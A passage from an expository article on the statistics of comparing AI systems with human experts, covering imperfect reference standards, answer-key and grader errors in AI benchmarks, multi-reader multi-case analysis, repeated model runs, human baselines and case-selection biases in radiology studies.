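- measured specificity = *b* × true specificity + (1 − *b*) × (1 − true sensitivity)

How much an imperfect reference standard lowers measured sensitivity depends heavily on how common the disease is. With the same reference standard, a perfect reader would have a measured sensitivity of 95% if half the patients had the disease, but only 16% if 1% did, because most of the patients it labelled positive would then be healthy.

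Independent errors do, however, scale one combined measure by the same factor for every reader. Adding the two formulas shows that measured sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 equals the true value of the same sum multiplied by (*a* + *b* − 1), which is 0.67 in the example. The gap between any two readers on this measure shrinks by a third, but the better reader stays ahead.

The formulas can also be used in reverse, to estimate a test's true accuracy from its measured accuracy. In one of Sherwin's examples, a test with a measured sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 80% has true values of 91% and 86%. This correction requires the reference's error rate, which is usually unknown. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of AI for detecting strokes, therefore recalculated its results for a range of plausible error rates. The correction also assumes that the test's errors are independent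 of the reference's. Sherwin considers that reasonable when the two work by different mechanisms, which is hard to argue when both are people looking at the same image.

### Errors in common

If a radiologist and the reference panel tend to misread the same images, the study counts their shared mistakes as correct answers. The table below uses the same 1,000 patients, with a panel of experts as the reference standard. The last three readers are actually equally accurate.

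| Reader | True sensitivity and specificity | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | 100% | 68% | 99% |
| Errors independent of the panel's | 95% | 66% | 94% |
| Half of errors on the same patients as the panel's | 95% | 82% | 97% |
| All errors on the same patients as the panel's | 95% | 100% | 100% |

If the first reader is a machine that never makes a mistake and the third is a radiologist, the radiologist appears to find many more cancers than the machine. This is consistent with the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, where the measured difference in sensitivity or specificity between two tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors closely matched those of the reference and the other's did not.

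The bias can also favour the machine. If developers train an AI system on a panel's labels, it can learn the panel's consistent mistakes, though not its random slips. When tested against the same panel's labels, it could then outscore an equally good independent radiologist, as in the last row of the table. New test images don't remove this advantage if the same people label them.

Huh and colleagues used real X-rays to measure the effect of shared errors. Ten more radiologists and a commercial AI product read the 100 images, and the researchers scored their readings first against pathology and CT, then against each of the five expert standards.

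| Reference standard | Radiologists' accuracy | AI's accuracy | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology and CT | 80.3% | 91.0% | 10.7 |
| Most experienced radiologist | 84.1% | 86.7% | 2.6 |
| Majority vote of seven | 86.5% | 88.6% | 2.1 |
| Consensus of two | 84.7% | 87.9% | 3.2 |
| Consensus of three | 84.8% | 85.9% | 1.1 |
| Latent class analysis | 87.3% | 92.7% | 5.4 |

When the reference was the experts' majority vote instead of pathology and CT, most of the AI's lead disappeared, and the radiologists overtook it on specificity. The AI's specificity fell from 100% to 85.5%, and the radiologists' from 94.2% to 87.9%. Since the AI flagged no healthy person, all its "false alarms" against the vote were X-rays of patients whose cancer the experts had missed.

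Huh and colleagues suggest that the experts and the ten radiologists shared a human tendency to notice only clearly visible tumours. The AI's sensitivity was also higher when measured against the experts than against pathology. Huh and colleagues attribute this to its training on images in which experts had identified visible cancers. In this study the radiologists benefited more than the AI from sharing the experts' errors, but a product trained to match the experts more closely could benefit more than the radiologists.

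### Answer keys and graders in AI benchmarks

Tests of general-purpose AI often use an answer key as the reference standard. Experts write the questions and answers for a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Some of their answers are wrong. If 10% are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 90%, while a person who makes the same mistakes as the experts can score higher.

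*Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-focused AI model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, contain errors. Harder tests can have a much higher error rate. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the very difficult problems in FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update addressed errors in 42% of them, correcting 135 and removing 12. Models' scores rose, but their ranking stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

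Such errors can substantially lower a model's score. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a large audit of physics benchmarks, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. Of 308 apparent errors by AI models, the physicists attributed 194 to a flawed question or answer key, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model. After the audit, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written academic questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

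Most of that rise came from removing questions. The original score equals about 96 correct answers out of 202, and the corrected one about 91 out of 116. For this benchmark and three others, the physicists checked only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so a flawed question stayed in if the model's answer happened to match the key. Checking every question would probably have given a somewhat lower corrected score. The result for CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, is more convincing because the physicists repaired 29 of its 50 questions and removed only one. The model's score on it rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

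These corrected scores are for AI models. Comparing them with a human baseline scored against the old answer key would require rescoring the baseline too, which could raise or lower it. Human participants would gain marks where they had been right and the key wrong, and lose marks where they had made the same mistake as the question's author.

Graders also introduce errors. One program in the physics audit gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, an equal value. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026), a second automatic judge accepted 28% to 48% of the answers the official grader had marked wrong on one set of questions about images. Many tests, including the corrected physics evaluations, now use a language model as the grader. A model can recognise equivalent formulas, but if it is prone to the same error as the model under test,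 it may accept a wrong answer, much as a panel and a radiologist can miss the same tumour.

Errors can also raise scores. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier audit that added tests to SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark, and exposed incorrect software fixes that the original tests had accepted. Audits that start from a model's failures can't find such cases.

Open-ended tasks have no single right answer, so experts write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. If the same experts also do the tasks to set the human baseline, the rubric is likely to reward their approach, and a different but equally good answer from a machine will lose marks. Separating readers from the people who set the answers, as the FDA does, would help here too, although experts with the same training may still share blind spots.

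### Beating the experts who set the answers

If the right answer is whatever the experts say, every disagreement with them counts as an error. The experts score 100% by definition, so a test of this kind can show that a machine matches them but not that it is better.

This is true of the panel that sets the answers, but not of other experts. In the study by Elmore and colleagues, a machine that agreed with the specialist panel 85% of the time would have predicted the panel's diagnosis better than the average pathologist did (75.3%), whether or not the panel was right. Chen, Mermel and Liu recommend that researchers without a true reference standard report agreement and avoid terms such as accuracy and sensitivity. The difference between agreement and accuracy matters most for the best performers. Obuchowski describes a proposal to compare each of ten programs that measure lung tumours with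 the average of all ten. That would make the bad programs look better than they are and the good ones worse, because a program that is right when most are wrong is far from the average.

Later outcomes and biopsies can show that a machine is better than the panel itself. In the study by Huh and colleagues, the AI found 82.6% of the pathology-confirmed cancers, while the best of the five expert standards found 72.6%, and neither raised a false alarm. The study was small and half of its patients had cancer, so it doesn't establish how far ahead the AI would be in a clinic. But it is a counterexample to the claim that machines can't be shown to beat experts. The comparison was possible only because the correct answers didn't come from reading the X-rays.

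Outcomes are harder to use when doctors act on a prediction. If an AI system warns that a patient will deteriorate and treatment prevents it, the outcome makes the warning look wrong.

When people can check an answer themselves, a machine has another way to prove experts wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. Mathematicians can accept such a correction without trusting the machine because they can follow the argument. They still need to guard against incorporation bias. The physicists in the audit by Ansari and colleagues could see the model's answers while they assessed the answer key, so a persuasive wrong answer could have influenced some of them. It would be safer for experts to work out the answer before seeing the machine's.

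The argument is strongest for questions whose answers can't be checked, either directly or against a later outcome, such as which of two research plans is more promising. Experts can compare plans without knowing who wrote them, and may prefer the machine's. That would show that the machine writes plans experts like, but not that those plans would work.

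## Readers and cases as two samples, and how uncertain the comparison is

Even with a perfect reference standard, the scores in a reader study depend on which people took part and which cases they saw. Researchers who ask nine radiologists to read 200 mammograms usually want to know how radiologists in general would compare with a machine on future clinical mammograms. They have therefore drawn two samples, one of readers and one of cases, and chance can distort both. A different draw might include more skilled radiologists or mammograms with fainter cancers.

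### Why pooling the readings is wrong

When nine radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, their 1,800 readings are not independent, because radiologists tend to miss the same cancers. A confidence interval should therefore not be calculated as if they were. If ten radiologists read the same 100 cancers and always agreed, their 1,000 readings would contain no more information about sensitivity than 100 readings by one of them.

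Radiologists reading the same case agree only some of the time, so 1,000 readings of 100 cases are worth somewhere between 100 and 1,000 independent readings. To estimate the number, divide the total readings by the design effect, 1 + ρ(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of readings per case and ρ is the correlation between two readings of the same case. With ten readings per case and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 readings are worth about 182 independent ones. The correct confidence interval is then 2.3 times as wide as the one from pooling the readings as if they were all independent. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that language models express, applies the same formula to repeated answers by a model and calls pooling them "pseudoreplication".

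This correction accounts for the sampling of cases, but not for the fact that the ten radiologists are a sample too. A multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) analysis treats both as samples. According to *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022), it must account for the variation among readers and among cases, and for the correlations that both create.

Researchers can treat readers as a random sample, so that the result extends to similar readers, or as fixed, so that it holds only for the people who took part. They have the same choice for cases. Treating either as fixed usually gives a narrower interval, but only because the result doesn't extend beyond the readers or cases studied. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, ask researchers to state which populations their conclusions cover, and complain that many don't. The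 machine is normally treated as fixed because, as Dev Chakraborty explains in *Chapter 19 Introduction to the Obuchowski-Rockette method*, part of an online textbook, two algorithms under test are not random draws from a population of algorithms.

### The Obuchowski–Rockette model

The most general of the common methods for analysing such studies comes from a model that Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette published in 1995. In its simplest form, several readers judge the same cases, and each gets a score such as an AUC. The score of reader *j* is

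θⱼ = μ + Rⱼ + εⱼ

- μ is the average score that the whole population of readers would get over many sets of cases.
- Rⱼ is how much better or worse reader *j* really is than that average. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) across readers is σ²_R.
- εⱼ is the error, the difference between the reader's score in this study and the score that the same reader would average over many sets of cases. Its variance is Var.

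The error has two causes. The study's cases may be unusually easy or hard for that reader, and the reader may rate the same image differently on another day. Hillis and Schartz point out that researchers can't separate these causes unless the readers rate each case twice.

The model differs from a textbook analysis of variance because the errors of different readers are correlated. If the cases happen to be easy, every reader's score rises. Cov2 is the covariance between two readers' errors, and dividing it by Var gives their correlation. If each reader read cases from different patients, Cov2 would be zero.

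Var and Cov2 describe how much readers' scores would change, and how far they would change together, with other sets of cases. A study has only one set, so statisticians create substitutes from it. The jackknife leaves out one case, recalculates every reader's score, puts the case back and repeats this for each of the others. The bootstrap draws many new sets of the same size from the original cases, so that some cases appear more than once and others not at all. Both methods use the changes in scores across these sets to estimate Var and Cov2.

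### One algorithm against several readers

To compare an algorithm with a group of readers, one could treat the algorithm's score as a fixed target and test whether the readers' average differs from it. But the algorithm would also have scored differently on other cases. In *Chapter 10 Standalone CAD*, Chakraborty deals with this by subtracting the algorithm's score θ₀ from each reader's score:

ψⱼ = θⱼ − θ₀

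The analysis then tests whether the mean of these differences is zero. Subtraction removes any luck that affects people and the machine equally, such as a generally easy set of cases, but not the luck of drawing cases that suit one better than the other.

The differences follow the same model as before, with μ now standing for the readers' average advantage over the algorithm, and with Var and Cov2 describing the errors in the differences. The variance of their mean, for *J* readers, follows in three steps:

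1. The readers' true skills are independent of one another, so the variance of their average is σ²_R / J.
2. The errors are not independent. The variance of their sum contains J variances and J(J − 1) covariances. Dividing by J² gives the variance of their average, (Var + (J − 1)Cov2) / J.
3. Skill and error are independent of each other, so the two results add up to (σ²_R + Var + (J − 1)Cov2) / J.

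The same expression can take a more revealing form:

variance of the mean difference = Cov2 + (σ²_R + Var − Cov2) / J

As the number of readers grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but Cov2 does not change. If a thousand radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, we would know very precisely how well radiologists read those mammograms, but we would still be uncertain how well they would read others. Only adding cases can reduce Cov2, which falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of cases.

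The second form is also easier to use, because the ordinary variance of the readers' observed scores estimates σ²_R + Var − Cov2. Researchers can therefore divide that variance by the number of readers and add Cov2.

### Nine radiologists and 200 mammograms

Chakraborty applies the method to data similar to those from a 2013 study by Hupse and colleagues, in which nine radiologists and a detection program read 200 mammograms, 80 with one malignant mass each and 120 with no cancer. The readers rated their suspicion from 0 to 100 and marked the most suspicious place, and a cancer counted as found only if the mark was close enough to it. The score is the share of cancers found when the reader raises false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases.

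The program scored 0.592. The radiologists scored between 0.65 and 0.81, with an average of 0.71, so their average advantage was 0.119. The variance of their nine scores was 0.00281, and Cov2 was 0.00307.

| | Cases fixed | Cases random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the mean difference | 0.00281 / 9 = 0.00031 | 0.00031 + 0.00307 = 0.00338 |
| Standard error (its square root) | 0.018 | 0.058 |
| 95% confidence interval for the radiologists' advantage | 0.078 to 0.16 | 0.0044 to 0.23 |
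| *p*-value | 0.00015 | 0.04 |

Both columns come from the same readings. On these 200 mammograms, radiologists of this kind are clearly better than the program. On mammograms in general, they are probably better, but their advantage could be anywhere from almost nothing to 23 percentage points.

Cov2 makes up 91% of the variance in the right-hand column, so even an unlimited number of radiologists would have narrowed the interval only to about 0.01 to 0.23. Doubling the number of mammograms to 400 would have narrowed it to roughly 0.04 to 0.20, if the variance halved.

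It is also easy to overestimate the differences between readers. Chakraborty's results list 0.00281 as the reader variance σ²_R, but this is the variance of the observed scores, which includes error. Subtracting Var − Cov2 (0.00228) leaves only about 0.0005 for real differences in skill. That is a standard deviation of about 0.02, compared with 0.05 for the observed scores. The difference in skill between the radiologists who scored 0.81 and 0.65 was probably smaller than their scores suggest.

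Whether the radiologists and the program differ significantly in AUC depends on whether cases are treated as fixed or random. The radiologists averaged 0.849 and the program scored 0.817, a difference with a *p*-value of 0.012 if cases are fixed and 0.32 if they are random. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the radiologists scored 0.493 and the program 0.45, and the difference is not significant in either analysis. But with cases treated as random, the interval for that difference runs from a 16-point advantage for the program to a 24-point advantage for the radiologists, which is far too wide to show that they are equally good.

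Hupse and colleagues treated the cases as fixed, but they were aware of the limitation. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD could work as second reader, Dutch researchers say* quotes them as saying the difference was "very dependent on the dataset analyzed".

A later study by Kooi and colleagues compared a program with four radiologists and did account for the uncertainty from sampling cases. The researchers used software designed to compare two imaging methods, so they entered four copies of the program's ratings, as if four identical readers had used a second method. Chakraborty applied the same approach to the nine-radiologist data and got the same *p*-values as with his own method. But the software's estimate of the variation in skill among the radiologists was zero, so its output would be a poor basis for planning another study.

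### How many readers and cases a study needs

To plan a study, researchers choose the smallest difference they want to be able to detect and work out how many readers and cases they need. Hillis and Schartz demonstrate this with data from Carolyn Van Dyke, who compared two kinds of MRI scan for finding aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Five radiologists read both kinds of scan for 114 patients, 45 of whom had a tear. The average AUC was 0.941 for spin-echo scans and 0.897 for cine scans, which show moving images. The confidence interval for the difference ran from just below zero to 0.088, so the difference could have been negligible or important.

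Comparing two methods requires the full version of the Obuchowski–Rockette model. The score of reader *j* with method *i* is

θᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here τᵢ is the effect of method i, and (τR)ᵢⱼ is what reader j gains or loses with that method beyond the average effect. The variance of (τR)ᵢⱼ is σ²_TR. The errors now have three covariances.

| Covariance | Whose errors it links | Correlation in the Van Dyke data |
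|---|---|---|
| Cov1 | The same reader with different methods | 0.43 |
| Cov2 | Different readers with the same method | 0.43 |
| Cov3 | Different readers with different methods | 0.30 |

The variance of the difference between the two methods' average scores is

(2 / J) × (σ²_TR + Var − Cov1 + (J − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3))

General skill, σ²_R, has dropped out because the same people use both methods. It remains when researchers compare people with an algorithm, because only one side has human readers.

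Hillis and Schartz calculated how many patients a new study with five radiologists would need for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 in AUC.

| Readers | Cases | Patients needed | What the result would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 213 | Similar radiologists and similar patients |
| Fixed | Random | 126 | Similar patients, read by these five radiologists |
| Random | Fixed | 166 | Similar radiologists, reading these same patients' scans |

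Treating the readers as fixed removes σ²_TR, which accounts for the possibility that other radiologists would benefit more or less from spin-echo scans. The study therefore needs 87 fewer patients.

With the cases fixed, the only error left is each reader's own inconsistency. The study still needs many patients, because this inconsistency averages out over more readings. Estimating how much readers vary from only five of them also makes the test more demanding. The figure of 166 is probably too high, because Van Dyke's radiologists read each scan only once, so Hillis and Schartz had to use an upper limit for the radiologists' inconsistency.

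Researchers can partly make up for a shortage of readers by adding cases, or the reverse. With both treated as random, six radiologists would need 170 patients and eight would need 134. If a different group of radiologists read each kind of scan, a study with about as many patients (135) would need 20 radiologists instead of eight. With only three radiologists reading both kinds, even 2,000 patients would not be enough, because σ²_TR / J does not shrink as patients are added. The mammogram study had the opposite problem, too few cases, which more readers could not make up for.

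Hillis and Schartz therefore recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any study whose result should apply to other readers. If a study has fewer, they advise treating the readers as fixed and limiting the conclusion to those readers. Four is a low minimum, because the estimate of how much readers vary is then based on only four people.

The predicted numbers used to be much larger. Chakraborty recalls in *Chapter 20 Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis* that he simulated 2,000 studies in which the methods were equally good and applied the original 1995 test. A test at the 5% level should have wrongly found a difference in about 100 of them, but this one never did. It required such strong evidence that it also missed real differences, and researchers who relied on it would have planned needlessly large studies. Hillis later corrected it by changing the degrees of freedom, which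 determine how large a result must be to count as significant.

### Tasks, baseliners and repeated runs

The same reasoning applies to tests of general-purpose AI, with tasks in place of cases and baseliners in place of readers. These tests also have a third source of variation, the model's own output. A language model generates its words partly at random, so it can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Chakraborty could treat the detection program's output as constant because such programs give nearly the same result every time they process an image.

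Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much this matters. They gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each model five times on every problem, with each of two prompts. If *N* is the number of problems and *R* the number of runs per problem, the variance of a model's score is

(σ²_b + μ_w / R) / N

where σ²_b reflects how much the model's chance of success differs between problems, and μ_w how much its results vary between runs of the same problem. More runs reduce only the second part.

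In this test the second part, the variation between runs, was small. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems. Even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. Zhou and colleagues used a setting that keeps randomness fairly low, so reruns may help more at other settings.

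They also calculated the interval a researcher would get by treating all 495 runs of a model as independent. For a claim about new problems, it was about half as wide as it should have been. For a claim about only these 99 problems, it was about twice as wide as necessary, because pooling the runs counts lasting differences between problems as random variation between runs. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking were too close to separate.

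The error from pooling can be even larger. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analysing such tests, cites work by Miller in which the correct standard errors were more than three times the usual ones. Statistical testing of any kind is also uncommon in language-model benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reports that only 16% of those it reviewed included any.

A human baseline adds uncertainty from the choice of people to the uncertainty from the choice of questions and the variation between model runs. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) measured all three in a test based on a detective board game. Five computer science students and a range of AI models answered 37 questions about 11 mysteries. Two of the models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, took the test five times each. Leelawat and Griffin placed the models on an estimated distribution of human scores, then used the bootstrap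 to resample the people, the questions and the runs, separately and together.

| What varies | GPT-5's human percentile (95% interval) | GPT-4.1's human percentile (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 98 | 53 |
| Runs only | 96 to 98 | 45 to 61 |
| Questions only | 90 to 100 | 34 to 71 |
| People only | 93 to 100 | 1 to 82 |
| All three | 86 to 100 | 0 to 91 |

GPT-5 was very probably better than most students of this kind. Leelawat and Griffin say GPT-4.1 performed "at average human level", but the data are compatible with almost any level from the worst student to one in the top tenth. Five runs would have suggested a range of only 16 percentile points.

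These intervals are probably too narrow. Resampling five people tends to understate how much a wider group would vary. The questions also came in sets of two to five about the same mystery, and both models did worse, relative to people, on the longer mysteries. The 37 questions are not fully independent, so resampling whole mysteries would have been safer.

The same issue arises in *HugAgent* (2025), a test of how well AI models can simulate the reasoning of individual people. The variation between runs did not include the uncertainty from the choice of people, so the researchers resampled the 54 participants. The models' intervals for predicting how a person's beliefs would change reached at most 72.7, while the human interval started at 80.9. The intervals overlapped for inferring a person's current beliefs, and the researchers claimed no difference on that task. The human figures came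 from only 13 participants, whom the researchers tested again after 14 days to see how consistent they were, so the human interval measures something different from the models' intervals.

A published interval is hard to interpret without knowing which sources of variation it covers. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an example sentence in which experts score 62% on average, with a 95% interval of 51.7% to 72.3%, and adds that every expert took the full test. This is more than many developers report. But the interval could describe other experts taking the same test, the same experts taking a similar test, or both, and developers would need to add a sentence saying which.

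### Two people per task

Human baselines are expensive for tasks that take experts hours or days, so developers may be able to afford only one or two attempts at each task. In an invented example, a developer has 50 tasks, each scored pass or fail. Twenty experts do five tasks each, so two experts attempt every task. The experts succeed in 60% of their attempts. An AI model, run five times on each task, succeeds in 75%.

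Testing two experts on a single task gives very little information about how many experts could do it. If both succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the share of experts who could do the task runs from 16% to 100%. If one succeeds and the other fails, it runs from 1% to 99%. Two failures would give almost no support to a claim that the model can do a particular task "that experts can't".

The average over 50 tasks is more useful. With *P* people in total, *n* people per task, *N* tasks and *R* runs, the variance of the gap between the model and the experts is

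σ²_P / P + (σ²_D + σ²_E / n + σ²_M / R) / N

The example assumes the following values:

- σ²_P, the variance in skill between experts, is 0.01 (a standard deviation of 10 percentage points).
- σ²_D, the variation between tasks in the model's advantage, is 0.10.
- σ²_E, which covers luck and each expert's particular strengths, is 0.15.
- σ²_M, the variation between the model's runs, is 0.05.

| Design | Human attempts | 95% interval for the model's lead, in points |
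|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 20 experts, two per task | 100 | 2 to 28 |
| 50 tasks, the same two experts on all of them | 100 | −3 to 33 |
| 50 tasks, 40 experts, four per task | 200 | 4 to 26 |
| 100 tasks, 40 experts, two per task | 200 | 6 to 24 |

Two people per task are just enough to show that the model is ahead of the average expert, but not whether its lead is trivial or very large. If the same two people do all the tasks, it is uncertain whether the model is ahead at all. In practice that design would be worse than the table suggests, because the developer would have to estimate the variation among all experts from just two. With a total of 200 attempts, adding tasks is better than adding people to the existing tasks. More runs of the model would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would only narrow the interval in the first row to one running from 3 to 27 points.

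Spreading the work over 20 experts makes their average more reliable, but each expert's score then depends on only five tasks, which may happen to be easy or hard, so the individual scores are almost useless. With the values above, they would have a standard deviation of about 24 points, compared with only 10 for the experts' real skill. At 75%, the model would be more skilled than about 93% of experts but would score higher than only about 74% of them. The top scorer would probably have passed all five tasks, largely by luck.

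If people choose their own tasks, or the developer assigns tasks by specialty, differences in skill get mixed up with differences in task difficulty, on top of the effects of luck. A chemist who passes four out of five chemistry tasks may be more skilled than a biologist who passes two out of five biology tasks, or may have had easier tasks, and there is no way to tell which from the data if they had no tasks in common. If more people attempt the easy tasks than the hard ones, pooling all attempts also raises the human baseline, while the model still has to do every task. Averaging the attempts at each task first, and then averaging over tasks, avoids this as long as each task has at least one attempt.

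When readers don't have time to judge every case, medical researchers can use a split-plot design. They divide the readers and cases into groups, and every reader in a group judges all of that group's cases. Obuchowski, Gallas and Hillis, in *Multi-reader ROC studies with split-plot designs*, found that this can be statistically efficient while reducing the number of readings per person. According to Hillis and Schartz, it requires more cases in total. For the 50 tasks in the example, the developer could randomly divide the experts into ten pairs and give each pair its own five tasks. This would take no more attempts than before, and the scores within each pair would be comparable because both experts would have done the same tasks. Larger groups with more tasks per group would allow better comparisons between individuals, but every expert would have to do more work.

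## How the choice of cases changes the result

The cases in a reader study are rarely a random sample of those that readers would meet in practice, although the usual formulas for the study's uncertainty assume they are. Researchers choose cases so that the test set contains enough cancers or difficult images, and their choices can favour either people or the machine. Adding more cases chosen in the same way narrows the confidence interval without correcting this bias.

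A single study can combine four effects of this kind.

| Effect | How the test differs from practice | People's results | Machine's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum bias | The cases are clearer or harder than usual | Change | Change |
| Enrichment with diseased cases | Disease is more common | Only the meaning of a positive result changes | Only the meaning of a positive result changes |
| Prevalence effect | Readers expect more disease and adjust to it | Change | Stay the same |
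| Laboratory effect | No patient depends on the reading | Change | Stay the same |

A program normally gives an image the same score whether half of the other images show cancer or one in 200 does, and whether or not a patient is waiting for the result, but a person's score may change with either condition.

### Clear-cut cases and difficult ones

Spectrum bias arises when the people in a study are easier or harder to classify than those in practice. In the classic account, *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein argued that a test can seem better than it is, both at confirming a disease and at ruling it out, unless the study covers a broad range of diseased and healthy people. Their examples were the test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood protein linked to cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial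 infection, both of which had caused early optimism and then disillusionment.

A pregnancy test would look excellent in an antenatal clinic, where most women are either clearly pregnant or there to accompany someone who is. It would do worse in the wider community, which includes women in the first days of pregnancy. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives this example and also simulates the effect. In the simulations, a person has the disease if a true value, such as blood sugar, is above a threshold. The test measures that value with some error, so it mostly misclassifies people near the threshold. In one simulated population, 20% of people had the disease and the values formed a single bell curve, with many people near the threshold. The test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In another population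 with the same prevalence, diseased and healthy people formed two separate groups, and the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%.

Difficult cases lower both human and AI scores, but not necessarily by the same amount. If an AI system is better than radiologists at detecting faint tumours and worse at everything else, it will outscore them on a test set full of faint tumours.

### Extra cancers and false alarms

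Enrichment means putting more diseased or difficult cases into a test set than occur in practice. Researchers add diseased cases to keep studies to a manageable size. A random sample of 10,000 screening mammograms might contain only 60 cancers, and few radiologists would read 10,000 images for a study.

Adding typical cancers does not in itself change sensitivity, specificity or the AUC, because none of them depends on the ratio of diseased to healthy cases. But the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, rises sharply. The table shows results for 10,000 people when the reader's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

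| | 50% have the disease | 0.6% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased people | 5,000 | 60 |
| Correctly flagged | 4,500 | 54 |
| Healthy people flagged by mistake | 500 | 994 |
| Positive predictive value | 4,500 / 5,000 = 90% | 54 / 1,048 = 5% |

A reader who seems right nine times out of ten in an enriched test would be wrong about 19 of every 20 people flagged in a screening programme.

Anyone who knows how common the disease is can correct for this, but the correction does not remove spectrum bias. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a doctor who is considering a test for bacterial infection, which 10% of the relevant patients have. One study compared infected patients from a hospital clinic with people who were there for bone and joint problems, and reported a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. A second study, in the general population, reported 72% and 92%. Using the correct prevalence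 with both sets of figures, the doctor would calculate that a positive result is right 78% of the time according to the first study but only half the time according to the second.

In practice, the share of diseased cases and their difficulty often change together. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point rise in prevalence.

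### Readers who expect to find cancer

People tend to miss things they seldom see. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did.

Radiologists may also miss cancers more often when cancers are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe secretly added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to a hospital's breast screening caseload over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing the extra cases. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, where the share with cancer was 50%.

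| | In the clinic | In the test session |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms among healthy women | 20% | 27% |

In the test session, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. The rise in false alarms could be due to chance, but the pattern suggests that readers lower their threshold when they expect more disease. This is compatible with a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, in which the AUC did not depend on prevalence, although a 2008 reanalysis found that the readers' confidence ratings did. If readers only move along the same ROC curve, an enriched test set gives a misleading sensitivity and specificity but a fair AUC.

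A lower threshold may not explain the whole result. The radiologists found 18 percentage points more of the cancers in the test session than in the clinic, while their false alarm rate rose by only seven points, so they may also have distinguished cancers from other cases better. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the session differed from the clinic in more than prevalence.

Telling radiologists how many abnormal cases to expect seems to have little effect on their readings. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues had 22 radiologists read the same 30 chest X-rays, 15 of them abnormal, on two occasions. Before each reading, they told the radiologists how many abnormal X-rays to expect, and one group was told nine on one occasion and 15 on the other. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists accuracy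 unaffected by expected findings*, the researchers found no evidence that these expectations affected the radiologists' interpretation. But even nine in 30 is a far higher rate of disease than radiologists see in screening, so the experiment provides little evidence about the difference between a rate of 50% and one of 1%.

Comparing separate studies makes it even harder to isolate the effect of prevalence. Kundel (2000), in *Disease prevalence and the index of detectability*, surveyed 12 studies of lung cancer detection, with prevalence ranging from 0.9 to 476 cases per 1,000 people. The survey used a measure, in standard deviations, of how well readers separated diseased from healthy cases. It fell from 3.9 at low prevalence to 1.4 at high prevalence. Kundel proposed that readers were on the same kind of ROC curve throughout but used stricter thresholds when cancer was rare, which can raise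 the measure without any change in skill. On his suggested curve, however, cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 0.1% would raise the measure by only about 0.9. Much of the 2.5 drop probably has another cause, such as harder cases in the studies with many cancers.

### Reading when no patient depends on it

The laboratory effect is the change in people's performance when their answers have no consequences. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms that they had once read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On the mammograms they had read before, the radiologists' decisions about whether to recall women for further tests had been significantly better in the clinic, on average (*p* = 0.035), and the radiologists had differed less from one another there (*p* < 0.01).

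This seems to contradict Evans and colleagues' finding that radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic. Verification bias may be one reason. Evans and colleagues used cases with a known answer, but the radiologists in Gur's study had originally decided which women to recall, and those recalls may have led to most of the diagnoses in the set.

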